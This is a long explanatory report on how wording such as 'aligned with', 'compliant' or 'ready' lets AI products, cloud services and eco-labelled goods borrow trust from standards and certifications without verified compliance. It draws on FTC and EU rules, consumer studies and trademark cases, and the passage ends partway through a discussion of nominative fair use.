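# Near-miss labels: how claims of being "aligned with" or "compatible with" AI safety standards gain trust without compliance

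## What a certification mark promises and what a near-miss label is

A certification mark is a sign that sellers may put on a product only if the product meets requirements set by the sign's owner. *Certification mark applications*, a guide from the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), gives the example of a dishwasher with two logos. The LG logo tells the buyer who sells the machine. The Energy Star logo belongs to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which doesn't sell dishwashers but certifies that this one meets its efficiency standards. A standard is a written set of requirements against which somebody can judge a product, an organisation or a person. With a near-miss label, a seller names or evokes a standard but claims something weaker than verified compliance with it. Common forms are "compatible with", "aligned with", "inspired by" and "ready for".

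Companies that sell AI have good reason to cite standards, because binding law is arriving slowly and corporate customers want some evidence of care in the meantime. Anda Bologa of the think tank CEPA describes ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, as the field's first global trust mark. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold certificates to it. A company without a certificate can still mention the standard, but how much assurance the mention gives depends on its exact wording.

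### One product, five sentences

Take an invented AI assistant called Brindle, which drafts replies to patients' messages for hospital staff. Its maker could tell a hospital any of the following:

1. An accredited certification body has certified the way we develop and run Brindle to ISO/IEC 42001.
2. An outside consultant has assessed the way we develop and run Brindle against ISO/IEC 42001.
3. The way we develop and run Brindle is compliant with ISO/IEC 42001.
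4. The way we develop and run Brindle is aligned with ISO/IEC 42001.
5. The way we develop and run Brindle is inspired by ISO/IEC 42001.

The product and the standard stay the same throughout. What changes is the relation word, the word that links the one to the other.

When the company says "certified", it makes claims that outsiders can check. It is saying that a certificate exists, that an independent body issued it, that an accreditation body has recognised that certifier as competent, and that the certificate's scope (exactly what the auditors assessed) includes Brindle. A hospital could catch a false claim by phoning the certifier or searching CertSearch, a public database that lists only accredited certificates, according to ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification*. But the certificate covers the company's process for finding and managing risks, not what Brindle writes to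 patients, and as Bologa points out, it does not guarantee that a chatbot's answers are accurate.

The consultant sentence commits the company to less than a quick reader may think. It states only that an assessment took place, so it would still be true if the consultant had found twenty serious gaps. A hospital can ask for the report to see the result.

"Compliant" is in one respect a bigger claim, since it covers every requirement in the standard, but only the maker's own judgement supports it. One unmet requirement would make it false. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies to assess risks and document decisions, so a company with no documented risk assessment is not compliant. But companies keep these documents internally, and a hospital may never see them.

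"Aligned with" has no threshold. A company that meets two thirds of the requirements can use the phrase in good faith, and so, perhaps, can one that meets a tenth. The phrase is even harder to refute when the document only offers suggestions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a playbook for its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and tells organisations that they may borrow "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as apply to them, so it is difficult to imagine how a company could fail to align with it. The verbs used with these frameworks have no settled ranking either. In its *Cybersecurity Framework FAQs Using The Framework*, NIST calls "using", "adopting" and "implementing" its older cybersecurity framework "fairly interchangeable".

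"Inspired by" is a claim about what somebody had in mind. It would be false if nobody at the company had ever looked at the standard, but an outsider has almost no way to find that out.

### Who does the checking

A conformity assessment is any check that requirements are met, and specialists classify these checks by who carries them out. NIST's *Conformity Assessment Basics* defines the first party as the supplier, the second party as the purchaser, and a third party as an independent body with no interest in the deal between them. An audit that Brindle's maker conducts on itself is a first-party assessment, while an inspection of the maker by the hospital's own security staff is a second-party one. Only a third party can issue a certification in the strict sense.

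A consultant who only examined the company may qualify as a third party, but one who also helped build the system has a stake in the verdict. Certification auditors generally agree not to consult for a client during an audit or for a set period afterwards. The company pays in either case, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, does not regard payment alone as a problem. Its guides on environmental marketing, in eCFR's *Certifications and seals of approval*, give the example of a paper company that pays a non-profit certifier a reasonable fee. The FTC does not consider this deceptive, because consumers expect certification to cost money.

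A third-party certificate depends on several organisations with separate jobs. For ISO/IEC 42001, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote the standard. ISO does not certify organisations itself. Private certification bodies carry out the audits and issue the certificates, and accreditation bodies formally recognise certifiers as competent and independent. Accreditors review a certifier's records on matters such as impartiality and auditor competence, and watch its auditors at work in the field. Bologa reports that the UK Accreditation Service accredited its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, the British Standards Institution, in January 2026.

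Few outsiders are left to check the accreditation bodies at the top of the system. Carnahan and Phelps (2018) explain in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a NIST primer, that these bodies declare their own conformity with the international rules for accreditors. The chain of third-party checks therefore rests on a first-party statement. Peer assessment, in which staff from similar bodies evaluate one another, provides some further assurance.

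The government controls far more of the certification process under FIPS 140, the US federal standard for cryptographic modules, which are the components that encrypt data.

| Job | ISO/IEC 42001 | FIPS 140 |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the standard | ISO and IEC | NIST |
| Examines | Private certification bodies | Private laboratories, whose testing a government validation programme verifies |
| Accredits the examiner | National accreditation bodies | NIST's laboratory accreditation programme |
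| Keeps the register | Certifiers publish lists; CertSearch pools accredited certificates | The validation programme |
| Can withdraw approval | The certification body | The validation programme |

An organization that both approves products and keeps the register of approvals is well placed to define the words companies use to link their products to a standard, and NIST has done so for FIPS 140. ISO keeps no register of certificates. It owns its name and logo, forbids companies to imply that it has endorsed them, and recommends the wording "certified to ISO 9001:2015" for its quality management standard. But its guidance on the use of its name has no rule for "aligned with".

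US law also places duties on anyone who registers a certification mark. *The Unregulated Certification Mark(et)* (Fromer, 2017) explains that the owner must control the use of the mark, must not make or sell the goods it certifies, and must not turn away a seller who meets the standard. An owner who breaks these rules can lose the registration. Fromer objects that the law demands little else. Certifiers may keep their standards vague and redefine them without oversight, so a real mark can also mislead.

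### Six kinds of near-miss label

Near-miss labels differ in what they lack, and the most familiar kind uses a weaker word for how the product relates to the standard. For FIPS 140, NIST reserves "validated" for a module that an accredited laboratory has tested and that has a certificate number. "Compliant" means that the vendor believes its product meets the requirements but has not put it through validation. The two words sound like synonyms to people outside the trade.

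A label can also be accurate but cover less than the reader assumes. A vendor that builds a validated module into a larger product may write "FIPS 140-3 Inside" but may not call the whole product validated, and NIST warns that nobody has checked whether the product uses the module correctly. Carnahan and Phelps make the same point with a coffee pot, where a safety standard for the cord doesn't help a buyer who is worried about the heating element. AI certificates raise the same problem. Large technology companies have obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification for parts of their AI operations, so a customer has to find out whether those parts include the product on offer.

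Some labels, such as "ready", "in process" and "committed", mark an earlier stage on the way to approval. "Committed" is weaker than "ready", since the company may not have started. In May 2026 the learning-software company Moodle announced that its government product had reached "Ready" status under FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government vets cloud services. In *Moodle for Government achieves FedRAMP Ready status*, Loganbill (2026) promised to explain what the status means, which many such notices don't do. These labels can also become outdated. About two months later FedRAMP (2026) retired "Ready" as a route to certification, and its marketplace now uses the name "Legacy FedRAMP Ready".

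When a scheme has several grades, a seller can name the scheme and leave out the grade. On 4 May 2026 FedRAMP replaced the word "Authorization" with "Certification" across its listings and sorted certified services into classes A to D, which stand for different levels of assurance. A cloud company that advertised "FedRAMP Certified" without naming its class would be telling the truth, but an agency would not know whether the service suited its data.

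Other labels come from a scheme that resembles the one the buyer has in mind, or that merely resembles a certification scheme. The FTC's environmental guides describe a lighting manufacturer whose sales brochure carries the seal of an "EcoFriendly Building Association". The manufacturer is a member, but the association has never evaluated its lamps. The FTC considers the seal deceptive because readers will probably assume that the association has evaluated them. A prominent note that the seal refers only to membership would largely fix this, provided the manufacturer also limited its environmental claims to those it can support.

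The hardest near-miss labels to spot come with a certificate, a seal and perhaps an auditor's signature, but the certifier behind them is lax or not independent. Fromer cites a "Made in USA" certification that its owner gave out without checking where the goods came from. In another of the FTC's examples, outsiders hold a majority on the board of a certifier of "non-toxic" products, but industry members can veto any change to the standards. The FTC would call that seal deceptive because it falsely implies that the certifier is independent.

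Experts disagree about how far to distrust a certifier that has no accreditation. *Self-Certification Is Not a Real Thing* (2017), which the quality auditor Denise Robitaille wrote for the International Accreditation Forum, dismisses such certificates as wallpaper. ISO says that accreditation is not compulsory and that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. The forum had an interest in the stricter view because it was an accreditation association whose members collect fees from certifiers. Still, a buyer who cannot watch the audit has little besides accreditation by which to judge a certifier.

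### When a near-miss label deceives

Under FTC policy (1983), a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances and if it is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does with the product.

Under this test, a seller can deceive with literally true words if they create a reasonable but wrong expectation and the seller leaves out the fact that would correct it. The claim need only mislead a significant minority of reasonable consumers, and if it has two reasonable meanings, one of them false, the seller is responsible for the false one. If a fair share of buyers took "aligned with ISO/IEC 42001" to mean that an auditor had visited, Brindle's maker could be in trouble even if every word were true. Fine print might not help, since the FTC judges the overall impression and assumes that many people read only the headline.

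It would help the maker, though, that the FTC judges a claim from the standpoint of its audience, since a hospital's procurement office should know more about certificates than a patient does. The agency may also want evidence, such as a survey, of how people read a claim that is only implied. "Compliant" might also count as an opinion. The FTC generally doesn't act against honest opinions when consumers understand whose opinion it is and how little supports it, but it does act when people reasonably take the opinion for a statement of fact. A bare "ISO/IEC 42001 compliant" on a product page looks much more like a fact than an opinion.

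A weaker claim can also be the honest one. Robitaille has no patience with companies that "certify" themselves, but she accepts that a company which openly declares its own compliance is being candid, even if she gives the declaration little weight. She also recalls unaccredited auditors who stated in writing that they had found a system in order and that this was not a certification. Customers accepted the statement, she thinks probably because it was frank. Cost matters too, and Bologa expects small AI vendors to struggle to pay for consultants and auditors. Carnahan and Phelps regard a supplier's own declaration as a normal tool where a failure would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls can deal with bad products. It is not obvious that a failure in software that writes to patients would do little harm.

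Some standards and frameworks have no official certification. ISO 26000, the guidance standard on social responsibility, states that it is unsuitable for certification, and *It's Crystal Clear* (2010), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes any certificate to it as a misuse. NIST does not certify or endorse use of its cybersecurity framework and has no plans to start. Its AI framework likewise has no official certificate comparable to the one for ISO/IEC 42001. A company that follows such a document closely can only say so in words like "follows" or "aligned with", which a company that has merely skimmed it can also use.

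The two companies differ in how much detail they give. Suppose Brindle's maker wrote: "We meet the standard's requirements on risk assessment and documentation. We have not yet met those on monitoring, and no outside body has checked our work." This claim of partial compliance sounds weaker than "aligned with ISO/IEC 42001", but it would be far more useful to a hospital.

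## Eco-labels: certified, rival and self-made

Near-miss labels appeared on timber, coffee and soap long before any company described its AI as aligned with a standard. An eco-label is a symbol or phrase that marks a product as better for the environment than others of its kind. A seller can get one from a public authority or an independent scheme, get one from a scheme run by its own industry, or make its own. Because all these labels appear on the same shelves, researchers have been able to test how buyers interpret them, and lawmakers in the United States and Europe have had to decide which ones to allow.

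### Two labels for the same forest

In 1992 governments at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro failed to agree on a binding treaty to protect forests. A year later environmental groups, timber traders and community organisations founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) to pursue some of the same goals through the market. The FSC writes rules for managing forests. Outside auditors inspect forests against those rules, and owners who pass may sell their timber under the FSC logo. The FSC's members vote in three chambers, for environmental, social and economic interests, and each chamber has a third of the votes, so timber companies cannot change the rules alone.

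The US timber industry answered with its own scheme. In 1994 its trade association, the American Forest & Paper Association, adopted the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) and required its members to take part. In the first years, companies promised to follow a set of principles and reported their own progress to the association. The SFI then had no product label and did not require outside audits.

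| | FSC | SFI in the mid-1990s | SFI today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Members in environmental, social and economic chambers | The industry's trade association | A separate non-profit with environmental, social and economic seats on its board |
| Who checks | Accredited outside auditors | The companies themselves | Accredited outside auditors |
| Product label | Yes | No | Yes |

The requirements differed too. The FSC bans genetically modified trees from certified forests, tightly restricts converting natural forest to plantations, and requires companies to get indigenous peoples' consent before logging on their land. The early SFI mostly asked companies to have policies and programmes, such as for replanting and protecting streams, and left much of the detail to them. One of its firmer rules limits the average clearcut to 120 acres (about 49 hectares), so some clearcuts can be much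 bigger.

The campaign group ForestEthics filed a complaint about the SFI with the FTC in 2009. A year later, its report *SFI: Certified Greenwash* argued that the SFI presented itself as independent although the timber and paper industry supplied nearly all its money. The SFI's defenders reply that accredited auditors now check every certified company, that the rules suit North America, where the law already forbids some of the worst practices, and that a standard large landowners will accept covers more land. The FSC also has critics. Its rules vary by region, so the same logo can stand for different logging practices. Greenpeace International let its membership lapse in 2018 because it no longer believed that the certificates reliably protected forests.

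The gap between the two schemes narrowed, mostly because the SFI changed. It introduced optional outside verification in 1998 and a product label a few years later, and in 2007 it separated fully from the trade association. Much of the pressure came from buyers. After a long campaign by the Rainforest Action Network, the home-improvement chain Home Depot promised in 1999 to give preference to certified wood, and timber companies needed a certificate that retailers would accept. The sociologist Christine Overdevest argued in *Socio-Economic Review* in 2010 that public side-by-side comparisons of the schemes, many by environmental groups, helped strengthen the weaker ones. The FSC also loosened its labelling rules. At first it allowed its logo only on products made wholly from certified wood, but it later let companies label mixtures.

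So a weaker rival does not always drag standards down, at least when large buyers and campaigners keep comparing it with the stronger one. But the SFI closed the gap most clearly on who does the checking. The two labels' auditors still check for different things, and a shopper cannot see this from the logos. Even professional buyers came to accept either label for some purposes. LEED, the US Green Building Council's rating system for buildings, had long given its certified-wood credit only for FSC timber, but in 2016 the council opened a trial route that also accepted SFI timber.

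The early SFI was fairly typical of labels that an industry runs for itself. *Which eco-labels deliver what they promise?*, by Nicole Darnall, Hyunjung Ji and Matthew Potoski (LSE Business Review, 2018), reports a comparison of the rules of 189 eco-labels from OECD countries. Labels with industry sponsors were the least likely to require an environmental assessment of the product or a third-party audit. Labels from environmental non-profits and standard-setting bodies had the strongest rules, and government labels fell in between. The researchers explain the government result by the fact that people judge government labels partly by how many companies use them. They compared only the written rules and did not measure whether one kind of label did more than another for forests, rivers or air.

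### What shoppers make of the labels

Darnall and her colleagues suggest that consumers use the sponsor's identity as a clue to how strict a label is, because few people know the rules behind it. They call the EU's flower logo Europe's most widely recognised eco-label, yet 40% of UK residents are not sure what it means.

There is some evidence that shoppers already look at who sponsors a label. *Third-Party Certification, Sponsorship and Consumers' Ecolabel Use* (Darnall, Ji and Vázquez-Brust, 2016) analysed an online survey that asked 1,278 UK consumers how likely each of five labels was to influence their choice in a shop. Three of the labels, the EU flower, the FSC logo and the Soil Association's organic symbol, required third-party certification. The paper treated the other two, the EU energy rating and the Möbius loop (the three chasing arrows of recycling), as labels without it. The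 survey also asked how far people trusted government, environmental groups and private companies to give them credible information about climate change.

People who trusted government more were 31% to 58% more likely to use the EU energy rating, the EU flower and the FSC logo, and those who trusted environmental groups more were 20% to 56% more likely. These figures come from a logistic regression, so they are best read as changes in the odds. Trust was associated with greater use whether or not the label had third-party certification, and the researchers conclude that people who trust a sponsor do not look any further. If they are right, a trusted name on a near-miss label could give buyers much of the assurance they expect from an audit.

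Darnall and colleagues also think that certification can win over people who distrust business. Consumers who distrusted companies were 19% more inclined to buy products with the Soil Association symbol, which the researchers class as a business label with outside audits, but no more inclined to buy products with the Möbius loop, an uncertified recycling symbol. This part of the argument is weaker, because the same consumers were also 19% more inclined to use the EU energy rating, which has no third-party certificate, and 22% more likely to say that eco-labels affected their purchases. They may just like labels more than other people do. The Soil Association is also a charity, so it is an odd example of a business sponsor, and a recycling symbol is a weak test of how people treat uncertified green claims. The survey also had no question on whether people knew which labels were audited.

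An experiment can deal with some of these problems, because the researchers decide who sees which label. Rossi and Rivetti (2020), in *Assessing Young Consumers’ Responses to Sustainable Labels*, showed 315 students in southern Italy a picture of a chocolate bar from an invented brand. Some students saw the logos of Fairtrade and UTZ, two certification schemes for cocoa, and others saw no logos. The wrapper also carried one of two company statements about its recycled paper, or none. The formal statement gave the percentage of recycled paper in the wrapper, and the friendly one made the same point in a warmer tone. The table gives the change each element made, in euros in the last row and on five-point scales in the others.

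| Students' response | Fairtrade and UTZ logos | Formal company claim | Friendly company claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the green message | +0.31 | +0.78 | +0.47 |
| Trust in the company | +0.18 (not significant) | +0.76 | +0.53 |
| Trust in the product's quality | +0.08 (not significant) | +0.54 | +0.45 |
| Intention to buy or recommend | +0.06 (not significant) | +0.60 | +0.41 |
| Most they would pay | −€0.01 (not significant) | +€0.17 | +€0.26 |

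The certified logos made the green message somewhat more believable but had no significant effect on anything else. The company's own sentence improved every response. Students would pay the most, €1.69 on average, for a bar with both the logos and the company's sentence. They would pay the least, €1.24, for a bar with only the logos, which was less than for a bar in a plain wrapper.

The students trusted the company's claim without mistaking it for a certificate. Rossi and Rivetti asked them whether a third party had certified the information on the wrapper. The logos raised agreement only from about 2.3 to about 3.0 out of 5, and the company's claims made no significant difference. The students knew, or at least did not deny, that the claim was the company's own word.

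The most likely reason is that participants understood the sentence but not the logos. Only 16% could match the Fairtrade logo with its purpose, and only 23% could match the UTZ logo. The experiment also gave the sentence an advantage, because a claim about recycled paper states a fact, while a logo relies on what people already know. In earlier research that Rossi and Rivetti (2023) review, people did offer more for certified products. One group of tasters offered €0.70 for ordinary chocolate and €1.31 for fair trade chocolate, and Belgian respondents offered a premium of about €2 for a fair trade bar. Other results agree with the experiment, including a seafood study by Sigurdsson and colleagues, cited by Rossi and Rivetti, in which unverified sustainability tags influenced people's choices more than real certificates did. Most participants in that study were unfamiliar with the certificates.

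A single unsupported word can change what people believe about a product. Mattsson and Söderlund (2020), in *Consumers’ reactions to unsubstantiated claims about ecological products*, showed each of 351 business students one of four products: bottled water, a bicycle tyre, Carlsberg beer or Dr. Martens boots. Half saw a version with the word "ecological" in the name or description, with no evidence or official label. These students rated how ecological the product was at an average of 6.79 on a scale from 1 to 10, against 4.46 for the others. They also rated the product as more natural, healthier and kinder to the environment.

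Some of that jump may come from how the question was asked. Students who had just read "ecological" on a bottle may have repeated the claim without much conviction when asked how ecological the product was. The effect was also weaker on questions closer to buying, and overall opinion of the product rose only from 6.21 to 6.71. An earlier conference paper, *This product is ecological!* (Mattsson and Söderlund, 2019), reports four experiments, three with products that they used again in 2020 and one with Ray-Ban sunglasses. The word raised belief that the product was ecological in all four, but it significantly improved overall opinion only for the bottled water. Mattsson and Söderlund suggest that people already know too much about a brand like Ray-Ban for one adjective to change their view.

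The studies' results seem to conflict partly because their designs differ. Mattsson and Söderlund compared an empty claim with no claim, so their results cannot show that self-made labels work better than certified ones. Rossi and Rivetti compared the two, but with an unknown brand and logos that few participants understood. Darnall and colleagues used well-known labels and found that the sponsor mattered, but they could not control who saw which label. All three studies relied on what people said they thought or would do. It seems that an unsupported claim easily changes beliefs about the thing it names, while its effect on purchases depends on what else the buyer knows. A certified label loses much of its advantage when buyers do not know what it certifies.

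Weak labels may also damage the good ones around them, a possibility economists have studied with formal models. *Coping with greenwashed ads* (2025), by Jörg Matthes of the University of Vienna and co-authors, reports a survey about tourism advertising of 465 young adults in the UK and 467 in Australia. Those who saw more greenwashing, meaning advertising that makes a company look greener than it is, were also more confused about eco-labels.

 

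According to Aline Vianne Barr's summary of the study for the university, the researchers measured the effect on spending by asking people how much more per night they would pay for a hotel with an environmental certificate than for an identical one without it. They then asked the same about a flight to New York. More confusion went with a lower premium among young Australians with weak environmental norms, meaning little sense of a personal duty to live sustainably, but with a higher premium among those with strong norms. The researchers surveyed people only once, in October 2021, so the results cannot show whether misleading adverts cause the confusion or whether confused people are quicker to suspect greenwashing.

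### How many green claims hold up

The best-known figures on misleading green claims come from *Environmental claims in the EU* (McGuinn, McNeill et al., 2020), a study for the European Commission. It examined 1,305 products and services in online shops and 1,616 advertisements, drawn from 15 member states. Of these items, 35% carried an explicit environmental claim, in words or as a logo. Assessors judged that 23% of all the items carried at least one potentially misleading claim, well over half of those with an explicit claim.

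Assessors found potentially misleading text on 21% of the items and potentially misleading logos on 5%. Fewer items had logos than written claims, but the written claims were also more likely to be a problem where they appeared. Roughly 70% of the items with a written claim had a problem with it, compared with about 30% of the items with a logo.

Legal experts then assessed whether each of 150 selected claims was clear, accurate and supported by evidence that the public could check. They counted a claim as potentially misleading if it failed any of these tests, and 80 of the 150 (53.3%) did. Of the 150, 61 (about 40%) lacked support. Vague claims typically used words such as "natural", "sustainable", "eco" or "bio".

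People often stretch these numbers. Of the 150 claims that the researchers picked out for closer study, 53.3% were vague, misleading or unfounded. The European Commission's *Consumer protection*, its announcement of a new law on green claims, correctly applies this figure only to the claims examined. The European Environmental Bureau's *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier* states that three out of four products carry a green claim and that over half of these claims are vague, misleading or unfounded, as though the study had assessed the whole market.

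A later check has a similar limit, because it covered only claims that already looked dubious. In November 2020 the Commission and national consumer authorities examined 344 such claims online, mostly for clothing, cosmetics and household equipment. The authorities had reason to believe that 42% of the claims were false or deceptive and might break EU law, and 37% involved vague wording (Thomson Reuters Foundation, 2021). In 57.5% of cases the seller gave too little information for anyone to judge the claim, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Environmental claims and the problem of "greenwashing"*. The percentages are probably lower among all green claims.

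### The American answer: explain the seal

The FTC's Green Guides contain the main US advice on eco-labels. They are not legally binding, so to stop a label, the FTC has to show that it deceives people under the general test for deceptive claims.

Under the Guides, a seller must be able to support the claims a seal conveys, even if an outside body awarded it. A seal that gives no reason for the award is a particular problem because shoppers are likely to read it as a promise of broad environmental benefits, which hardly any product can deliver. In one FTC example, a window cleaner carries an "Environment Approved" seal from an independent, competent certifier that evaluated 35 environmental attributes. The FTC still considers the seal alone likely to deceive. The maker could fix this by prominently stating that the seal covers only certain attributes and directing shoppers to a list of them.

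The FTC allows companies to award seals to themselves if they disclose it. In one FTC example, a paint company advertises with a "GreenLogo" seal that it invented. Readers will probably assume that an independent expert awarded the seal, so the company has to state clearly that it awarded the seal itself and what limited benefits the seal refers to.

A seal from an industry association can also be acceptable to the FTC. In the FTC's example, a trade association certifies degradable materials, and the seal does not deceive consumers about independence as long as a recognised standards body wrote the requirements and an independent auditor applies them objectively. Today's SFI, which is audited, is much closer to that example than the self-reporting of the 1990s was.

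The FTC has acted against the crudest cases. In 2011 it settled with the owner of Tested Green, a business that had sold environmental certificates for $189.95 or $549.95 without testing anything. In 2017 it settled with Moonlight Slumber, a maker of baby mattresses that had advertised with a "Green Safety Shield" without disclosing that it had created the shield itself.

### The European answer: no seal without a scheme

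Since 27 September 2026, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) has banned any sustainability label that neither rests on a certification scheme nor comes from a public authority. Companies can therefore no longer make a self-made seal legal by adding an explanatory note. The directive defines a sustainability label as a voluntary trust mark or quality mark, public or private, that promotes a product, process or business by its environmental or social characteristics.

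The directive defines a certification scheme as one in which a third party verifies that a product, process or business meets certain requirements, and which allows those that pass to use the label. The scheme has to publish its terms and requirements and meet four conditions:

- Any trader who is willing and able to comply can join, on transparent, fair and non-discriminatory terms.
- The scheme's owner develops the requirements in consultation with experts and stakeholders.
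- The scheme has procedures for dealing with breaches, including suspending or withdrawing the label.
- A third party monitors compliance by an objective procedure, and its competence and its independence from both the trader and the scheme's owner rest on international, EU or national standards.

The last condition is stricter than it may look, because many label owners check their licensees themselves, and that is no longer enough for a private label. A trader's own seal fails outright, even if its small print is accurate.

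These conditions concern how a scheme works but set no minimum for what it requires of a forest or a factory. A scheme with modest requirements could meet all four if it consulted properly and hired independent auditors. On this reading, the directive would remove something like the SFI of 1995 from European shelves but would not help shoppers choose between the FSC and its audited rivals.

The ban is part of a blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances. According to the European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026), authorities do not have to show that a blacklisted practice affected the average consumer's decision. The FTC, by contrast, has to show that a claim is likely to matter to buyers.

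The directive also restricts generic claims such as "green" and "eco-friendly". A trader who makes one has to demonstrate "recognised excellent environmental performance", for example by meeting the criteria of the EU Ecolabel or of an officially recognised national scheme, or else spell out the claim clearly on the same packaging or advertisement. The European Commission adds that the rule also covers brand names, including those that contain "eco". A green background or a picture of a leaf is not by itself a generic claim, though it may still mislead. According to a legal analysis on JD Supra, the FTC already presumes broad environmental claims to be misleading, and the EU goes somewhat further by prohibiting them outright when they lack support.

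The directive covers only what businesses tell consumers. Member states may extend the protection to business customers, but EU law does not require them to. Where they have not, a company that sold cleaning products to hospitals under its own green seal would fall under other rules, such as those on misleading advertising.

### Early enforcement and the missing half

The Commission took its first enforcement step against governments. On 28 May 2026 it sent formal notices to 20 member states that had missed the 27 March deadline for passing national laws to implement the EmpCo Directive, according to Sandrin-Deforge (2026), in *EU Commission pushes for transposition of the EmpCo Directive on environmental claims*. In general, a court cannot apply an EU directive directly against a company if the state has failed to pass those laws.

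How strictly the rules are enforced will depend on national authorities and, in some places, on campaigners. Italy's competition authority can impose fines of up to €10 million, or up to 4% of annual turnover in certain cross-border cases, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *Countdown to September 2026*. Ireland's Department of Enterprise names the country's consumer protection commission as the enforcer. The German environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe promises in *Neue EU-Richtlinie gegen Greenwashing* to keep spot-checking companies and to take legal action over breaches.

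Regulators could already act against self-made labels before the ban. The travel site Booking.com removed its "Travel Sustainable" label in March 2024 after criticism from the Dutch consumer authority, Travel Weekly reports. The label's ratings drew on information the hotels reported about themselves.

The EU had planned a second law, the Green Claims Directive, to cover the claims that companies make in words. The Commission's proposal of March 2023 would have required companies to support explicit environmental claims with evidence and have an independent verifier check them before publication. In 2024 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, softened the plan with a simplified procedure that exempted four types of claim from the advance check, to limit the burden on businesses. In June 2025 the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal,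 objecting that the rules would reach very small firms, and the final negotiations stopped. Gros (2026) wrote in August 2026, in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing*, that only half of the two-part system had survived, so companies may no longer make unfounded claims but have no clear way to prove that their claims are true.

The half that survived is stricter on logos than on text, although McGuinn and colleagues found fewer problems with logos. A vague word like "green" now needs an explanation or proof of excellent performance. But a specific claim, such as the percentage of recycled paper in a chocolate wrapper, needs no outside check before the product goes on sale. It has to be true, and the authorities can ask for evidence afterwards. Rossi and Rivetti's students found this kind of claim more convincing than two certified logos.

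## Court cases and laws on using another's protected name

Eco-label rules mainly protect shoppers, but the owner of a respected name also has reasons to object when someone else attaches a qualifier to it. In American trademark law, the outcome depends on whether the wording is likely to confuse people. International and European rules protect some place names even when nobody is confused. Neither approach helps buyers much when the owner of a name issues the weaker label itself, as Microsoft did in the year before it released Windows Vista.

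### The "Master CISSP" case

The International Information Systems Security Certification Consortium, a non-profit known as ISC2, created a certification for computer-security specialists in 1990. People who pass its exam and meet its other requirements may call themselves a Certified Information Systems Security Professional, or CISSP, which ISC2 registered as a certification mark in 1997. Security University, a for-profit company, runs courses that prepare people for the exam. Nobody disputed that the company could use the mark to describe what its courses were for, according to the Second Circuit's appeal ruling in the case between them, *International Information Systems Security Certification Consortium, Inc. v. Security University, LLC* (2016). Instructors who held the certificate could also mention it, as long as they followed ISC2's rules on the mark.

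From May 2010 Security University advertised a teacher, Clement Dupuis, as a "Master CISSP" and a "CISSP Master". One advert invited readers to "Master the CISSP® Certification with Master CISSP® Instructor Clement Dupuis". Dupuis held the CISSP certificate, but ISC2, which issues it, has no higher grade called Master. In June ISC2's lawyer told the company to stop using the phrase. The company's founder, Sondra Schneider, wrote in an email that she would keep the word because a male teacher is a master "according to the dictionary". ISC2 sued that August. Only some of the adverts said that ISC2 did not endorse the classes.

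In 2014 a federal judge in Connecticut ruled for Security University without a trial. The judge considered only whether readers might be confused about who was offering the classes, and found no evidence that anyone could be. The judge also found it hard to imagine how somebody who had earned a certification could infringe the mark by using it, and thought the disclaimers further weakened any suggestion of ISC2's endorsement.

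The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, threw out most of that ruling in May 2016. It held that a mark's owner can also object if people are likely to think that the owner sponsors, approves or has some connection with the seller. Looking only at confusion about who is selling would make little sense for certification marks, since they generally don't tell buyers that. The judges cited an earlier case in which the frozen-food maker Luigino's printed Weight Watchers "Points" values on its own meals. Although everybody could see who had made the meals, Weight Watchers was likely to win because shoppers might think that it had worked out the values or endorsed the food.

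Earning a certificate does not settle whether a person or product may use its name in a particular way. A tea company once tried to register the name "Darjeeling Nouveau" for tea made entirely from certified Darjeeling. The US Trademark Board refused because tea drinkers were likely to confuse the name with the existing Darjeeling mark. A court also stopped the food distributor Sysco from selling "Supreme Certified Angus Beef", since customers would almost certainly think the owner of "Certified Angus Beef" had launched a new line. By the same reasoning, readers of the Security University adverts might suppose that ISC2 had added a level above the ordinary CISSP. ISC2 did not have to offer such a level, or show that Security University planned to issue one.

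The appeal judges sent the case back so that the lower court could apply the right test, without finding that Security University had broken the law. SCOTUSblog's *Security University, LLC v. International Information Systems Security Certification Consortium, Inc* records that the Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal in January 2017. ISC2 could still have lost. The Second Circuit considers how knowledgeable the buyers are, among other factors, and the adverts were for people preparing for the exam, many of whom must have known the certificate well. Readers could also have taken "Master" beside a teacher's name as praise of the teaching.

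### Naming a mark to refer to its owner's goods

Sellers often need somebody else's trademark to describe what they offer. Dorsey & Whitney's *Nominative Fair Use of a Trademark* (2016) gives the example of a travel agency that advertises trips to Disneyland, using the name to refer to the theme park and not to its own services. Lawyers call this nominative use, and nominative fair use when it is lawful. According to Arnold & Porter (2016), nominative fair use is particularly useful in comparative advertising, but the federal appeals courts disagree about how to test for it.

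The best-known test comes from the Ninth Circuit, which covers the West Coast. It dates from a 1992 case about a newspaper that had asked readers to vote for their favourite member of the pop group New Kids on the Block. Judges there use the test in place of their usual one for confusion. The Third Circuit, based in Philadelphia, treats nominative fair use as a defence, so a seller can win even if some buyers are likely to be confused. The Second Circuit rejected that approach because Congress had written a list of defences into the trademark statute and had not included this one. It also declined to drop its own confusion test, which has eight factors, including the strength of the mark, evidence of actual confusion and signs of bad faith. Instead, judges there must now consider three more questions on top of the eight factors:

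- Does the seller need the mark to identify the owner's product and its own?
- Does the seller use only as much of the mark as it needs for that purpose?
- Has the seller done anything to suggest that the owner sponsors or endorses it, or does its wording reflect the true relationship?

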